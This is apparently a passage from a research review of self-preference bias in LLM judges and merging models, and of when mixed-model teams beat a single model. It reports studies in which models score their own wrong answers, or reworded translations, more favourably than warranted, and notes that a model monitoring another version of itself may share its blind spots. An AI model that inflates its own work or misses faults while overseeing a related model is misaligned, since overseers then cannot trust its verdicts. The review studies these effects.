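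Other evidence that taste matters comes from the health conversations in HealthBench. Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to see which criteria made judges more lenient towards their own answers than towards others'. The effect was strongest for communication criteria, where judging their own answers increased the odds of an undeserved favourable verdict about 6.5 times as much as it did for criteria without a topic label. The 95% interval is very wide, from 1.1 to 38, but judges would have more room to apply their own taste to communication than to a medical fact.

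### Repeating the same mistake

A judge may also approve its own wrong answer because it repeats the mistake when it checks, as a person would if they marked their own exam without knowing whose it was. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post about *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* applies this argument to subjective questions, where two runs of the same model are also more likely to agree than runs of different models.

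Under this explanation, a judge can favour its own text without recognising it or preferring familiar wording. The explanation also predicts that a judge will be lenient towards any model that makes the same mistakes as the judge, as Goel et al. and Kuai et al. found. Its clearest prediction is that a judge should treat another model's answer exactly like its own if both contain the same mistake.

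Roytburg and colleagues came close to testing this when they restricted the matched answers to those with the same wrong final answer. Many judges had little or no excess preference for their own answers to begin with, as we would expect if shared mistakes were the cause. The largest Qwen judges still favoured their own answers, so a shared final answer doesn't fully explain their preference. However, two solutions can reach the same wrong number through different reasoning, and a judge may find its own reasoning more convincing.

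Repeated mistakes may also explain why self-preference in the LiveCodeBench experiment was stronger for the longest programs than for the shortest. The self-preference ratio was 0.90 for the quarter of cases in which the judges' own programs were shortest and 5.32 for the quarter in which they were longest. Longer programs probably solve harder problems, which are easier to misread and make errors harder to spot.

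GPT-5's verdicts suggest that the effect can be specific to one model. On 221 tests that both GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B had failed, GPT-5 was 7.1 times as likely to pass its own failures as GPT-oss-120B's (95% interval 3.9 to 23.5). Both models come from OpenAI, so a general preference for OpenAI's models can't explain the gap. Shared error could explain it if the two models failed the tests for different reasons.

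### Labels without a change in content

All of these explanations concern the text itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having models choose story elements instead of writing prose. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a list of 200 one-sentence elements. Each model chose 20 that would work together in a story and did this 30 times, producing 300 selections in total. A simple classifier still identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

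Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other criteria, without knowing which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than they gave the other models' selections. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5, while Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points lower. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly, so the high scores Kimi gave its own selections were largely deserved.

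The team fitted a regression that adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, and found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. They also found no significant average self-preference in an alternative analysis that kept all ten judges and allowed the bias to differ between them. However, the bias varied widely between judges, so some may still favour their own selections while others mark them down.

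In the second experiment, the team changed only the label. They paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. The judge then scored each selection three times with the label "your own selection" and three times with a label attributing it to another language model. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points. The selection's actual source had no significant effect, and the label had the same effect whether it was true or false.

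All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but not all in the same way. The table compares some judges' scores with and without labels.

| Judge | Change with "own" label | Change with "other" label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

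Six judges raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for selections labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the rest.

Chae and colleagues repeated the label experiment with 90 research proposals written by the same ten models, after another model had evened out the style. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. It also raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility by 0.12 points, so the label doesn't simply make a judge more generous.

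Earlier results on labels were less consistent. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on XSum summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2. In the medical study, revealing which model had written each answer reduced self-preference by about 8%. The results may differ partly because a model's name also carries a reputation, and because a judge may not connect the name with itself. Chae and colleagues avoided both problems by leaving out names.

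Labels can therefore create a bias, but they can't explain the self-preference that other studies found when judges saw no labels. Chae and colleagues suggest that their labels give a judge the information about authorship that it would otherwise get from self-recognition. They also argue that if familiarity caused self-preference, the unlabelled experiment should have shown it, since each model's own choices would be the most familiar to it. That argument is weaker, because the sentences were the same for every model and the team didn't measure perplexity. A judge could have no preference for its usual story elements and still favour its usual phrasing.

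### Trained character

Developers also train models to have a particular character, or stable set of values and dispositions, which could affect their judgment without changing their ability. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) reports an experiment in which models with different trained characters scored the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family. Judges were also no better at recognising the author's character when the author came from their own family.

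Character therefore better explains why judges differ in their standards than why they favour themselves. This difference in standards can look like favouritism if a study compares the judges' raw scores. Garg was mainly concerned that a model overseeing another version of itself might share its blind spots. Such a monitor could miss a fault even if it showed no preference for its own text.

### Tests that distinguish the causes

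The explanations overlap, but they make different predictions about text that the judge didn't write and about false labels.

| Proposed cause | Does the judge favour a related model's text? | Does it favour equally familiar text by an unrelated model? | Does a false label change its verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Only if it mistakes the text for its own | No | Probably |
| Familiarity | Yes | Yes | No |
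| Shared style or taste | Yes, if the style is similar | Only if the style is similar | No |
| Shared error | Yes, if the mistake is the same | Only if the mistake is the same | No |
| Response to labels | Only if the label says "own" | Only if the label says "own" | Yes |

The label experiment gives the cleanest separation because it changed only the stated author. Comparing equally familiar texts is the best way to separate familiarity from self-recognition, but the results conflict. The older judges that Wataoka and colleagues tested treated their own text and equally familiar text alike. Pombal and colleagues divided outputs into four groups by perplexity and calculated the self-preference ratio in each. In the most familiar group, the ratio was 0.94 on IFEval and 1.03 on HealthBench, close to the 1 expected if familiarity explains self-preference. On LiveCodeBench it was 1.48 (95% interval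 1.10 to 2.61), so something besides familiarity, possibly recognition or shared error, seems to affect judges of code. In the less familiar groups, the ratios varied erratically from 0 to 17.6.

None of these studies varied recognition while holding familiarity constant. Doing so would mean repeating the 2024 training experiment with an open-weight judge and checking whether its preference for its own text still rose among answers with the same perplexity and the same mistakes.

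## What a merging model keeps, and how style narrows

A synthesiser produces merged text instead of votes, so researchers have to look for favouritism by checking which model's claims and wording survive. Few have done so, and the most detailed recent data on what merging loses come from a synthesiser that had no draft of its own to favour.

### From candidates to a merged answer

The synthesiser's prompt contains the user's question, the candidate answers and instructions. The model has to identify the candidates' claims, weigh them where they conflict, drop some and write up the rest. Many systems do all this in one call that returns only the finished answer, so a reader can't tell why a claim disappeared.

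The instructions themselves cause some of the losses. A merging prompt in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) tells the model to remove redundancy, choose the clearest phrasing and add no outside facts. If the candidates disagree and the model can't resolve the conflict, it must omit the claim or mark it as uncertain. A synthesiser that follows this prompt perfectly may therefore delete a correct claim because another candidate contradicted it. In *EdgeJury* (2026), the synthesiser selects strong segments, tries to resolve conflicts using written reviews, and rewrites the result for clarity and tone. The synthesiser is the same model as the strongest proposer, so it also judges the strength of its own segments.

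A merged answer can keep some of the candidates' style. *Thomson* (2026) describes a merging prompt with a rule that only the user's formatting requirements apply, because the synthesiser otherwise copies the candidates' formatting. Another rule forbids any mention of the candidates, since phrases such as "combining the best of both responses" had appeared in the output.

Wu and colleagues made the intermediate steps of merging visible by splitting the work between two calls to Grok 4.6. The first call, the "analyst", produces notes on the candidates' claims, conflicts, calculations and sources. The second, the "writer", receives only the question and these notes. For a question about New Zealand's structural steel market, GPT-5.6 Sol supplied a table of employment by year, and Claude Opus 5 suggested ways to estimate a missing official tonnage series. The analyst kept GPT's table, with an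 instruction to present it as a rough range and not as official data, and the final answer included that warning. The final answer scored 88.1 out of 100, while the three candidates scored between 58.9 and 81.7.

The same caution lowered the score on a question about insurance for investigative journalists. The analyst excluded any ranking of insurers that didn't compare their policy wording, and the final answer repeatedly expressed doubt about whether the user's budget would be enough. Two candidate answers got full marks on the budget criterion, but the merged answer got 1 out of 4.

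Merging can lose a detail that only one candidate included, a conclusion that most candidates rejected, or the candidates' differences in style. Each loss needs its own measurement, since a merged answer could keep every fact and still sound like a single author.

### Details that only one candidate has

The study's 100 tasks come from DRACO, a set of research questions with detailed rubrics. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 on every criterion, and Wu and colleagues counted a criterion as met at a score of 3 or more. They grouped the 3,519 criteria that describe desirable content by how many of the three candidates met them. The table compares two-stage synthesis with direct merging, in which Grok read the same candidates and wrote the answer in one call.

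| Candidates that met the criterion | Number of criteria | Met after two-stage synthesis | Met after direct merging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

Both methods kept nearly all the criteria that all three candidates met and lost about half of those that only one met. Criteria met by a single candidate were 16% of those met by at least one, but 68% of those that two-stage synthesis lost. This happened even though the analyst was told to retain "useful unique contributions". The rubric lists things that a good answer should contain, so the losses aren't just the removal of mistakes.

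The contrast between the rows probably overstates the effect of repetition. Points that all three candidates make may be the obvious ones, which Grok could have included without reading the candidates. The judge may also have scored slightly too high when it gave one candidate a 3 and the others a 2, in which case even a word-for-word copy might score 2 the next time. But with a stricter threshold of 4, two-stage synthesis still met only 54.9% of the criteria that one candidate had met.

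A lower score also doesn't always mean the text disappeared. In the insurance example, a list of suggested claims records passed almost unchanged from the notes into the final answer. The judge gave it a 2 because the criterion required the user to request the records as case studies under a confidentiality agreement. The percentages therefore measure whether the final answer satisfied the rubric, and only indirectly whether a candidate's content survived.

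### The reversal on 68 tasks

Two-stage synthesis scored 70.98 overall and direct merging 69.12, a difference of 1.87 points (95% interval 0.33 to 3.48). But the advantage depends on which tasks are included. Wu and colleagues requested Grok 4.6 for both methods. The provider labelled all the two-stage answers "grok-4.6-build", but it used that label for only 68 of the direct-merging tasks and labelled the other 32 "grok-4.6".

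On the 68 tasks with matching labels, direct merging beat two-stage synthesis by 1.69 points (95% interval 0.62 to 2.80) and won 43 tasks to 20. The totals imply that on the remaining 32 tasks, two-stage synthesis led by about 9.4 points and won 29 to 3. Two-stage synthesis's overall advantage therefore comes entirely from tasks on which the two methods may have used different versions of the model.

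The labels don't show whether the versions differed, and the researchers chose this subset after seeing the data. Still, the reversal makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the analyst's notes. The two-stage method also used about three times as many output tokens for merging and produced longer answers, averaging 4,746 words compared with 4,101. The coverage figures in the table are for all 100 tasks, so the gap between 51.1% and 43.7% could have the same causes as the gap in overall scores.

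### Minority conclusions

Losing a minority conclusion differs from losing a detail because the synthesiser can't give two contradictory conclusions as its final answer. It often has good reason to follow the majority. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), language models debated 1,754 questions, and 686 of the debates ended in a two-to-one split. The lone model was right in 175 of those splits (25.5%). A majority vote would have been right more often than the minority, but it would also have discarded a correct answer on about a tenth of all the questions debated.

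A synthesiser can do better than a vote because it reads the reasoning as well as the answers. *PoTRE* (2026) tested this on questions where at least one of four candidates was right but a larger group agreed on a wrong answer. A majority vote, by definition, recovers the correct answer in none of these cases. Synthesis recovered it in 22% to 41% of them, depending on the setting, so it still lost the correct answer most of the time.

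*Compute as Teacher* (2025) reports more favourable results. Its synthesiser merged several attempts by the same model and departed from the majority answer on 5–7% of questions. It was right in 82–86% of those cases. On about 1% of questions, it found the correct answer although every attempt was wrong. These percentages count only the cases in which the synthesiser overruled the majority, so they don't show how often it should have done so but didn't. Because the attempts all came from one model, the synthesiser also never had to choose between its own text and another model's. Extra training may help too. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to recover correct minority solutions.

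When a question has no correct answer, a summary that loses a minority view fails to represent the people who hold it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought they held a minority view. Every model tested wrote summaries that represented the self-described minority less well than the other participants. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) connects this to the longstanding problem of opinion smoothing, in which a summary blends varied opinions into one overall sentiment. Systems that treat frequency as a sign of importance are especially likely to leave out rare views.

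Merging three candidates is much easier than merging 1,000 opinions. But how often a claim appears can mislead a synthesiser in the same way, particularly if two of the candidates come from models that tend to make the same mistakes.

### Whose draft survives

A model shows self-preference in synthesis if it keeps more of its own draft than the draft's quality justifies. The study by Wu and colleagues can't test for this, because Grok wrote none of the candidates. The nearest direct evidence is an example in the appendix of the Mixture-of-Agents paper, in which Qwen1.5-110B-Chat was both a proposer and the synthesiser. Wang and colleagues wrote that its merged answer showed "a high preference for its own content", although the answer also included key points from Llama-3-70B and WizardLM. This is one example, and no other model merged the same answers for comparison.

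There appears to be no published study that keeps the candidates fixed, changes the synthesiser and measures whose content survives. One could reuse the answers that Wu and colleagues saved:

1. Split the answers by GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 into separate claims, and select the claims that appear in only one answer.
2. Have outside reviewers mark each claim as right or wrong and rate its importance.
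3. Remove the model names, shuffle the answers, and have each of the three models merge the same set. Grok, which wrote no candidate, can serve as a neutral fourth synthesiser.
4. Count how many of each model's unique claims appear in each merged answer.
5. Repeat the merges without the synthesiser's own draft.

The main measure would then be:

own-draft advantage = share of a model's unique claims kept when it merges − average share of the same claims kept when other models merge

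If 60% of Claude's unique claims survive when Claude merges and an average of 50% survive when other models merge, Claude's own-draft advantage is 10 percentage points. Like the same-candidate comparison for family preference, this measure holds the text fixed. The reviewers' marks would also show whether a synthesiser keeps its own *wrong* claims more often than other models keep them, which is the equivalent of harmful self-preference in a judge.

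The last step is necessary because a synthesiser also writes from its own knowledge, so Claude might include a claim because it would have thought of it anyway. If 8% of the claims unique to Claude's draft appeared when Claude merged without seeing that draft, and hardly any appeared when the other models did the same, much of the 10-point advantage could come from knowledge instead of preference.

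Wu and colleagues didn't test whose style survived. Their writer had little chance to preserve the candidates' style, because it could see their wording only through the analyst's notes. Style needs to be measured separately, and a classifier trained to tell the three models' writing apart could show whether a merged answer resembles the synthesiser's usual writing or that of a particular proposer.

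### Older evidence from mixed passages

Studies from 2024 tested related tasks on models now long out of date. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan et al., 2024) gave a model a question and two short passages, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a language model. Only one passage led to the correct answer, so the model's answer showed which passage it had followed. The passages were about the same length and in random order.

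A model answered 71–95% of the questions correctly when it had written the correct passage itself, but only 15–22% when the correct passage came from Wikipedia. The same model had answered all the questions in the second group correctly when given only the Wikipedia passage.

The researchers also varied which model wrote the passages and which model read them. The table shows results for questions where the Wikipedia passage was right and the machine-written one was wrong. It leaves out questions where the reading model's own knowledge agreed with either passage.

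| Model that answered | Model that wrote the passage | Followed the machine-written passage | Followed Wikipedia |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 67.8% | 12.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B | 67.2% | 15.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B | 69.9% | 18.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 | 62.4% | 26.8% |

GPT-3.5 followed its own passages 5.4 points more often than Llama followed them, and Llama followed its own passages 2.7 points more often than GPT-3.5 followed them. On a second set of questions, the differences were 10.2 and 2.3 points. These differences are small compared with the general preference for machine-written passages over Wikipedia, which ranges from 36 to 55 points in the table.

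This is close to the rotation that a test of synthesis needs, but the passages weren't fixed. Tan and colleagues built a new set of questions for each pairing (between 457 and 841 in the four rows above), so differences between the questions could explain the small advantage of a model's own text.

Their explanations for the larger preference also have little to do with authorship. The machine-written passages repeated more of the question's wording, and they were complete, whereas the retrieval system had cut the Wikipedia text at a fixed length. When the researchers generated longer passages and cut them too, the preference fell from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.22 for Llama, on a scale from −1 (always follow Wikipedia) to 1 (always follow the machine-written passage). In a system like Mixture-of-Agents, every candidate is a complete, machine-written answer to the same question,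 so most of this preference shouldn't carry over.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, reached a different result by having GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B rewrite human passages instead of inventing new ones, which kept the facts the same across versions. They found no overall self-preference when the models answered questions from these passages. However, when two passages had the same answer, they asked each model which passage it had used, and its response may have been inaccurate. In a separate rating task, Llama 2 still scored its own rewrites 0.56 points higher than the human originals on a five-point scale for one of the two collections.

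### Older evidence from self-refinement

A synthesiser also revises text, and *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models can rate their rewordings as improvements when the text is no better. Models translated sentences, then criticised and revised their own translations over ten rounds. The study measured bias as the model's score minus a human score, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect). For translations from Yoruba into English, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. One graduate student rated 50 examples per model at the start and end, and found no measurable improvement.

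In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic as one about four rats that had developed diabetes. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated". The errors stayed, but GPT-4 raised its score for the translation from −11 to a perfect 0. The human score was −11 for both versions. Across the translations, automatic measures of fluency and readability went up, but quality did not.

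Part of this growth could occur without favouritism. The procedure kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so random scoring errors would also raise the accepted scores. For the same reason, choosing the best of 32 attempts produced more bias than choosing from fewer. The main experiment didn't test whether the models overrated other models' translations in the same way.

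A smaller experiment started with outside text. GPT-4 and Gemini scored 100 translations from a separate system too harshly. After each model paraphrased the translations, their quality fell according to an automatic measure, but the model's scores became more favourable relative to that quality. A synthesiser that rewrites good material in its own words could similarly damage it and fail to detect the loss.

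### Accepting corrections

A more recent study, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026), found no such attachment when models considered specific corrections. Guey and Bougault had four mid-tier models answer IFEval prompts and selected 85 drafts that broke an instruction. For each draft, they prepared one small edit that a program confirmed would fix the fault without breaking anything else. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within its original conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

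The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of these valid corrections and the other models rejected 20.4%, a gap of −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to 2.7). Self-preference would have produced a positive gap. But the comparison depends on which outside model judged each draft. The writing models' rejection rates were all between 14% and 18%, while those of the outside models ranged from 9% for drafts by GPT-4o mini to 44% for drafts by Llama 3.3 70B. Strict outside judges could therefore hide the writing models' reluctance to accept corrections. Guey and Bougault say that their sample can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

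This doesn't contradict the self-refinement results. A model can overrate its own text and still accept a clear correction. Synthesis combines both situations. The 2026 result suggests that the synthesiser will often accept the correction when another candidate fixes a plain error in its draft. But no program can identify the right answer when the choice is about emphasis, structure or tone, and Guey and Bougault didn't test such cases.

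### Answers that are alike before merging

Even a perfectly fair synthesiser can't preserve variety that the candidates don't have. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. They had each model answer 100 of these requests 50 times each, with settings that encourage varied output. The main results cover 25 models. To measure similarity, they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists, with a maximum similarity score of 1.

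Each model's answers to the same request were highly repetitive, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers by different models were nearly as close, and the average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, from different developers, reached 0.82. When the 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Some wording also matched exactly. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began product descriptions with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

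A similarity of 0.82 doesn't mean that 82% of the content is the same. In the paper, randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs mostly answer different requests. Any two descriptions of an iPhone case will be somewhat similar because they share a subject. Without a baseline of different people's answers to the same requests, the scores don't show how much narrower the models are than human writers. The shared phrases and metaphors are better evidence of convergence, because the requests allowed many alternatives.

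Three candidates from three developers may therefore contribute fewer than three distinct ideas to a merged answer. Favouritism is also harder to detect, because a merged answer that resembles the synthesiser's draft may also resemble the others. The proposed test therefore counts only claims unique to one candidate.

### Convergence in base models

Jiang and colleagues suggested shared training data and training on text written by other models as possible causes. The second would be related to preference leakage. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the stage of training at which models' answers become similar. A base model first learns to continue text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it on examples of instructions and good responses, and later refine it using preferences or rewards. Using the same 100 requests and four open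 models, the researchers found that answers were already very similar after the instruction stage and became only slightly more so in later stages.

To find out whether the instruction examples caused this, they trained a base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the test topics. The model still had a favourite image for four of the five topics, such as a river for time. Then they added one metaphor for each test topic. When the added metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image appeared in 48–92% of new metaphors, compared with 1–12% when the added metaphor used the sixth most common image. Adding a food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and the model still described time as a river.

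Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction training can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their results limit this claim, because the model learned an implausible metaphor about time after five to seven copies. Training can therefore create a new favourite, though this takes more repetition than strengthening an old one.

Base models also converged without further training if the prompt resembled a chatbot's reply. Llama's metaphors for time were varied with a plain prompt, but 87% used a river when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help". The other two base models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases. All three most often described doubt as a shadow and language as a bridge.

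This suggests that combining models from different developers won't always restore variety, because part of the sameness may come from training text they share. However, the detailed experiments covered only metaphors about five topics and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers also didn't examine the original training text, which might itself include chatbot replies.

### How a small bias compounds

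Repeated selection can narrow style further. Imagine a large pool of answers in two equally good styles, where a share p has style A. A judge compares random pairs, and the winners form the next pool. If both answers in a pair have style A, an A answer wins. If the styles differ, A wins with probability q. The next share is therefore:

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)q = p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

When q is 0.5, the judge has no preference and the share stays the same. When q is 0.55, a pool that starts evenly divided changes as follows:

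| Round | Share of style A |
|---|---:|
| Start | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.575 |

The share is 73% after ten rounds and passes 90% after 22, by which point a bias that would barely affect a single comparison has almost removed the other style.

This example is hypothetical and assumes that every round uses only the previous winners and that the judge's bias never changes. The effect of that bias doesn't compound in a system that selects one answer for a user and then starts afresh. The example fits better when developers use a judge to filter training data for the next model, or when each layer of a system passes only its chosen answers to the next. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, describe a similar process in a theoretical study of recommender systems, where retraining on choices that the system influenced can narrow its suggestions and remove rare items first.

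Adding outside text limits the effect. If a tenth of each new pool came from outside, split evenly between the styles, style A's share would level off at about 69%.

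## Whether a mixed team keeps the benefit of its diversity

A team of different models can beat its best member if each model gets some questions right that the others get wrong. The system has to keep those good answers when it combines the models' outputs, and every weaker member adds worse answers to the pool. Two of the best-known studies of synthesis reach conflicting conclusions about whether mixing models is worthwhile.

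### Six models, or one model six times

Wang and colleagues, who introduced Mixture-of-Agents, found that mixing models helps. Their three-layer team of open models had a length-adjusted win rate of 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. To isolate the effect of diversity, they had Qwen1.5-110B-Chat merge either answers from different models or repeated answers from one model.

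| Answers merged | From different models | From one model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 58.8% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 56.1% |
| 6 | 61.3% | 56.7% |

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same benchmark, six models and synthesiser. Their design, Self-MoA, takes all the candidate answers from the strongest model available. When Qwen1.5-110B-Chat merged six answers from WizardLM-2-8x22B, the result had a win rate of 65.7%, compared with 59.1% when it merged one answer from each of the six models.

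The results are compatible if the two studies used different models for their single-model teams. Li and colleagues suspected this, but Wang and colleagues hadn't named the model behind their single-model scores. Another table in the Mixture-of-Agents paper suggests that it was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat. The table gives each model's score as a proposer when Qwen merges the outputs. Qwen scores 56.7%, the same as the single-model team, and WizardLM scores 63.8%, above the mixed team's 61.3%. If these scores come from repeated samples of each model, as the match suggests, then repeating Qwen was worse than mixing but repeating WizardLM was better, so the original paper already contained the Self-MoA result.

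WizardLM alone had a win rate of 53.1%, while the six models averaged 37.3%. Taking all six candidates from WizardLM therefore raised the average candidate's win rate by about 16 points, but raised the merged answer's by only 6.6. The mixed team's diversity probably made up for part of its lower average quality.

Self-preference could also have contributed. Qwen's own draft was among the answers it merged for the mixed team, but not when all six came from WizardLM. If Qwen gave its own draft too much weight, that would have lowered only the mixed team's results. Nobody has tested this by repeating the comparison without Qwen's draft, and the difference in quality is large enough to explain the result on its own.

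### What a weaker member costs

Li and colleagues also tested three small models with different strengths. Qwen2-7B was the best of the three on MMLU, Qwen2-Math-7B on the competition problems in MATH, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on CRUX, which asks for the inputs or outputs of short Python functions. They compared 13 mixtures of six answers with six answers from the best model for each task, using Qwen2-7B to merge the answers.

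| Benchmark | Best model alone | Best of the 13 mixtures | Six answers from the best model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| CRUX | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| MATH | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

On CRUX and MATH, every mixture did worse than the best model for that benchmark alone. On MATH, merging lowered the score even when all six answers came from the maths model. The cause may be the synthesiser, Qwen2-7B, which scored only 53.8% on MATH by itself. With the maths model as synthesiser, the score was 69.8%, although that model's short context left room for only three answers.

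This comparison favours Self-MoA because it assumes that someone knows in advance which model is best for each task. Averaged over the three benchmarks, six answers from DeepSeek-Coder scored 59.7%, while two of the mixtures scored 59.9% and 60.0%. The 3.8-point average advantage in the paper's abstract depends on switching models between tasks.

To separate quality from diversity, Li and colleagues fitted a regression to about 70 teams per benchmark. They varied the members and the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The regression has the form:

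team accuracy = α × average accuracy of the members + β × diversity + constant

They measured diversity with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many effectively distinct answers a set contains, and put both inputs on a common scale. An increase of one standard deviation went with the following gains in team accuracy:

| Benchmark | From quality (α) | From diversity (β) |
|---|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |
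| CRUX | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| MATH | 4.7 points | 2.8 points |

Diversity helped on all three benchmarks, but quality helped more, so a mixed team should do best when its members are about equally good. In one test, Li and colleagues first merged 30 answers from Qwen2-7B on MMLU. Adding answers from Llama 3.1 8B, which was about as accurate, raised the score by around 2 points. Adding answers from DeepSeek-Coder, about 5 points less accurate, lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

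Mixing models doesn't always give the best result, even when they are about equally strong. A mix of three answers from Llama and three from Qwen scored 70.7% on MMLU, compared with 69.0% for six from Qwen and 71.3% for six from Llama. Wu and colleagues cite the study as a reason to compare a merged answer with that of the team's strongest member as well as with the others.

Newer results still conflict, partly because researchers compare mixed teams with different baselines. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compared them with copies of one model, using the same number of calls. The mixed teams consistently did better, with both voting and debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) covers 230 mixed teams of small models. Three models debating for three rounds did no better than a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same three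 models. This comparison tests whether debate helps a mixed team, so the mixture itself could still be useful.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams with stronger members were mostly more accurate, from 93.7% for three strong models to 75.6% for three weak ones. But on knowledge questions, a weak or middling team beat its best member by at least 10 points in 19 cases.

### How good the selector has to be

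Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that the benefit of diversity depends on how a system chooses among the answers. In their model, a *selector* is whatever makes the choice, such as a judge, a panel or a vote:

output quality = s × best candidate + (1 − s) × team mean

Here "best candidate" is the average quality of the best answer to each question, and "team mean" is the average quality of an answer picked at random. The selector's skill, s, is 0 if the selector picks at random and 1 if it always finds the best answer.

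The alternative to a team is to call one strong model. The team does better only if s is above a threshold:

s* = (single-model quality − team mean) ÷ (best candidate − team mean)

Suppose the strong model's answers have an average quality of 0.70. A mixed team's answers average 0.62 because some members are weaker, but its best answer to each question averages 0.80. The threshold for s is then (0.70 − 0.62) ÷ (0.80 − 0.62) ≈ 0.44. A selector with s = 0.60 achieves 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.62 = 0.728, so the team is better than the strong model alone. With s = 0.30, the result would be 0.674, and the strong model alone would be better.

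The same example can show how self-preference might lower team quality. Suppose the selector with s = 0.60 also wrote one of the candidates, and its own answers are of average quality for the team. On 30% of questions it picks its own answer regardless of the others, and on the rest it selects as before. Its effective s falls to 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, just below the threshold. Team quality drops from 0.728 to 0.696, which is worse than the single model, although the candidates are unchanged. The team would do worse than the single model once the selector automatically picked its own answer on more than about 26% of questions.

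Self-preference does more harm when the selector's own answers are worse. If the selector is the strong model, whose answers average 0.70, the same self-preference leaves the team at 0.720. If the selector's answers average only 0.50, the team falls to 0.660. The 30% is invented for the example, since no study has measured self-preference on this scale.

The equation is true by definition, because it only rearranges Maryanskyy and colleagues' definition of s as the share of the distance between the team mean and the best candidate that the selector covers. It can predict results only if a selector's skill stays about the same across teams and tasks. This may not hold, since a judge that is good at spotting arithmetic errors may be poor at ranking essays.

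The threshold also depends on the assumption that extra answers from one model add nothing. Self-MoA is evidence against this, since merging six of WizardLM's own answers raised its score from 53.1% to 65.7%. If resampling raised the single model in the example from 0.70 to 0.74, the threshold would rise from 0.44 to 0.67, and a selector with s = 0.60 would now fall below it.

For synthesis, Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that s is about zero, because merging blends the best answer with the rest. The AlpacaEval results don't fit this either. The six-model team's merged answers had a win rate of 59.1%, compared with an average of 37.3% for its members and 53.1% for its best member. A synthesiser can combine a correct fact from one answer with a clear explanation from another, which no selector can do.

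### Selection against synthesis

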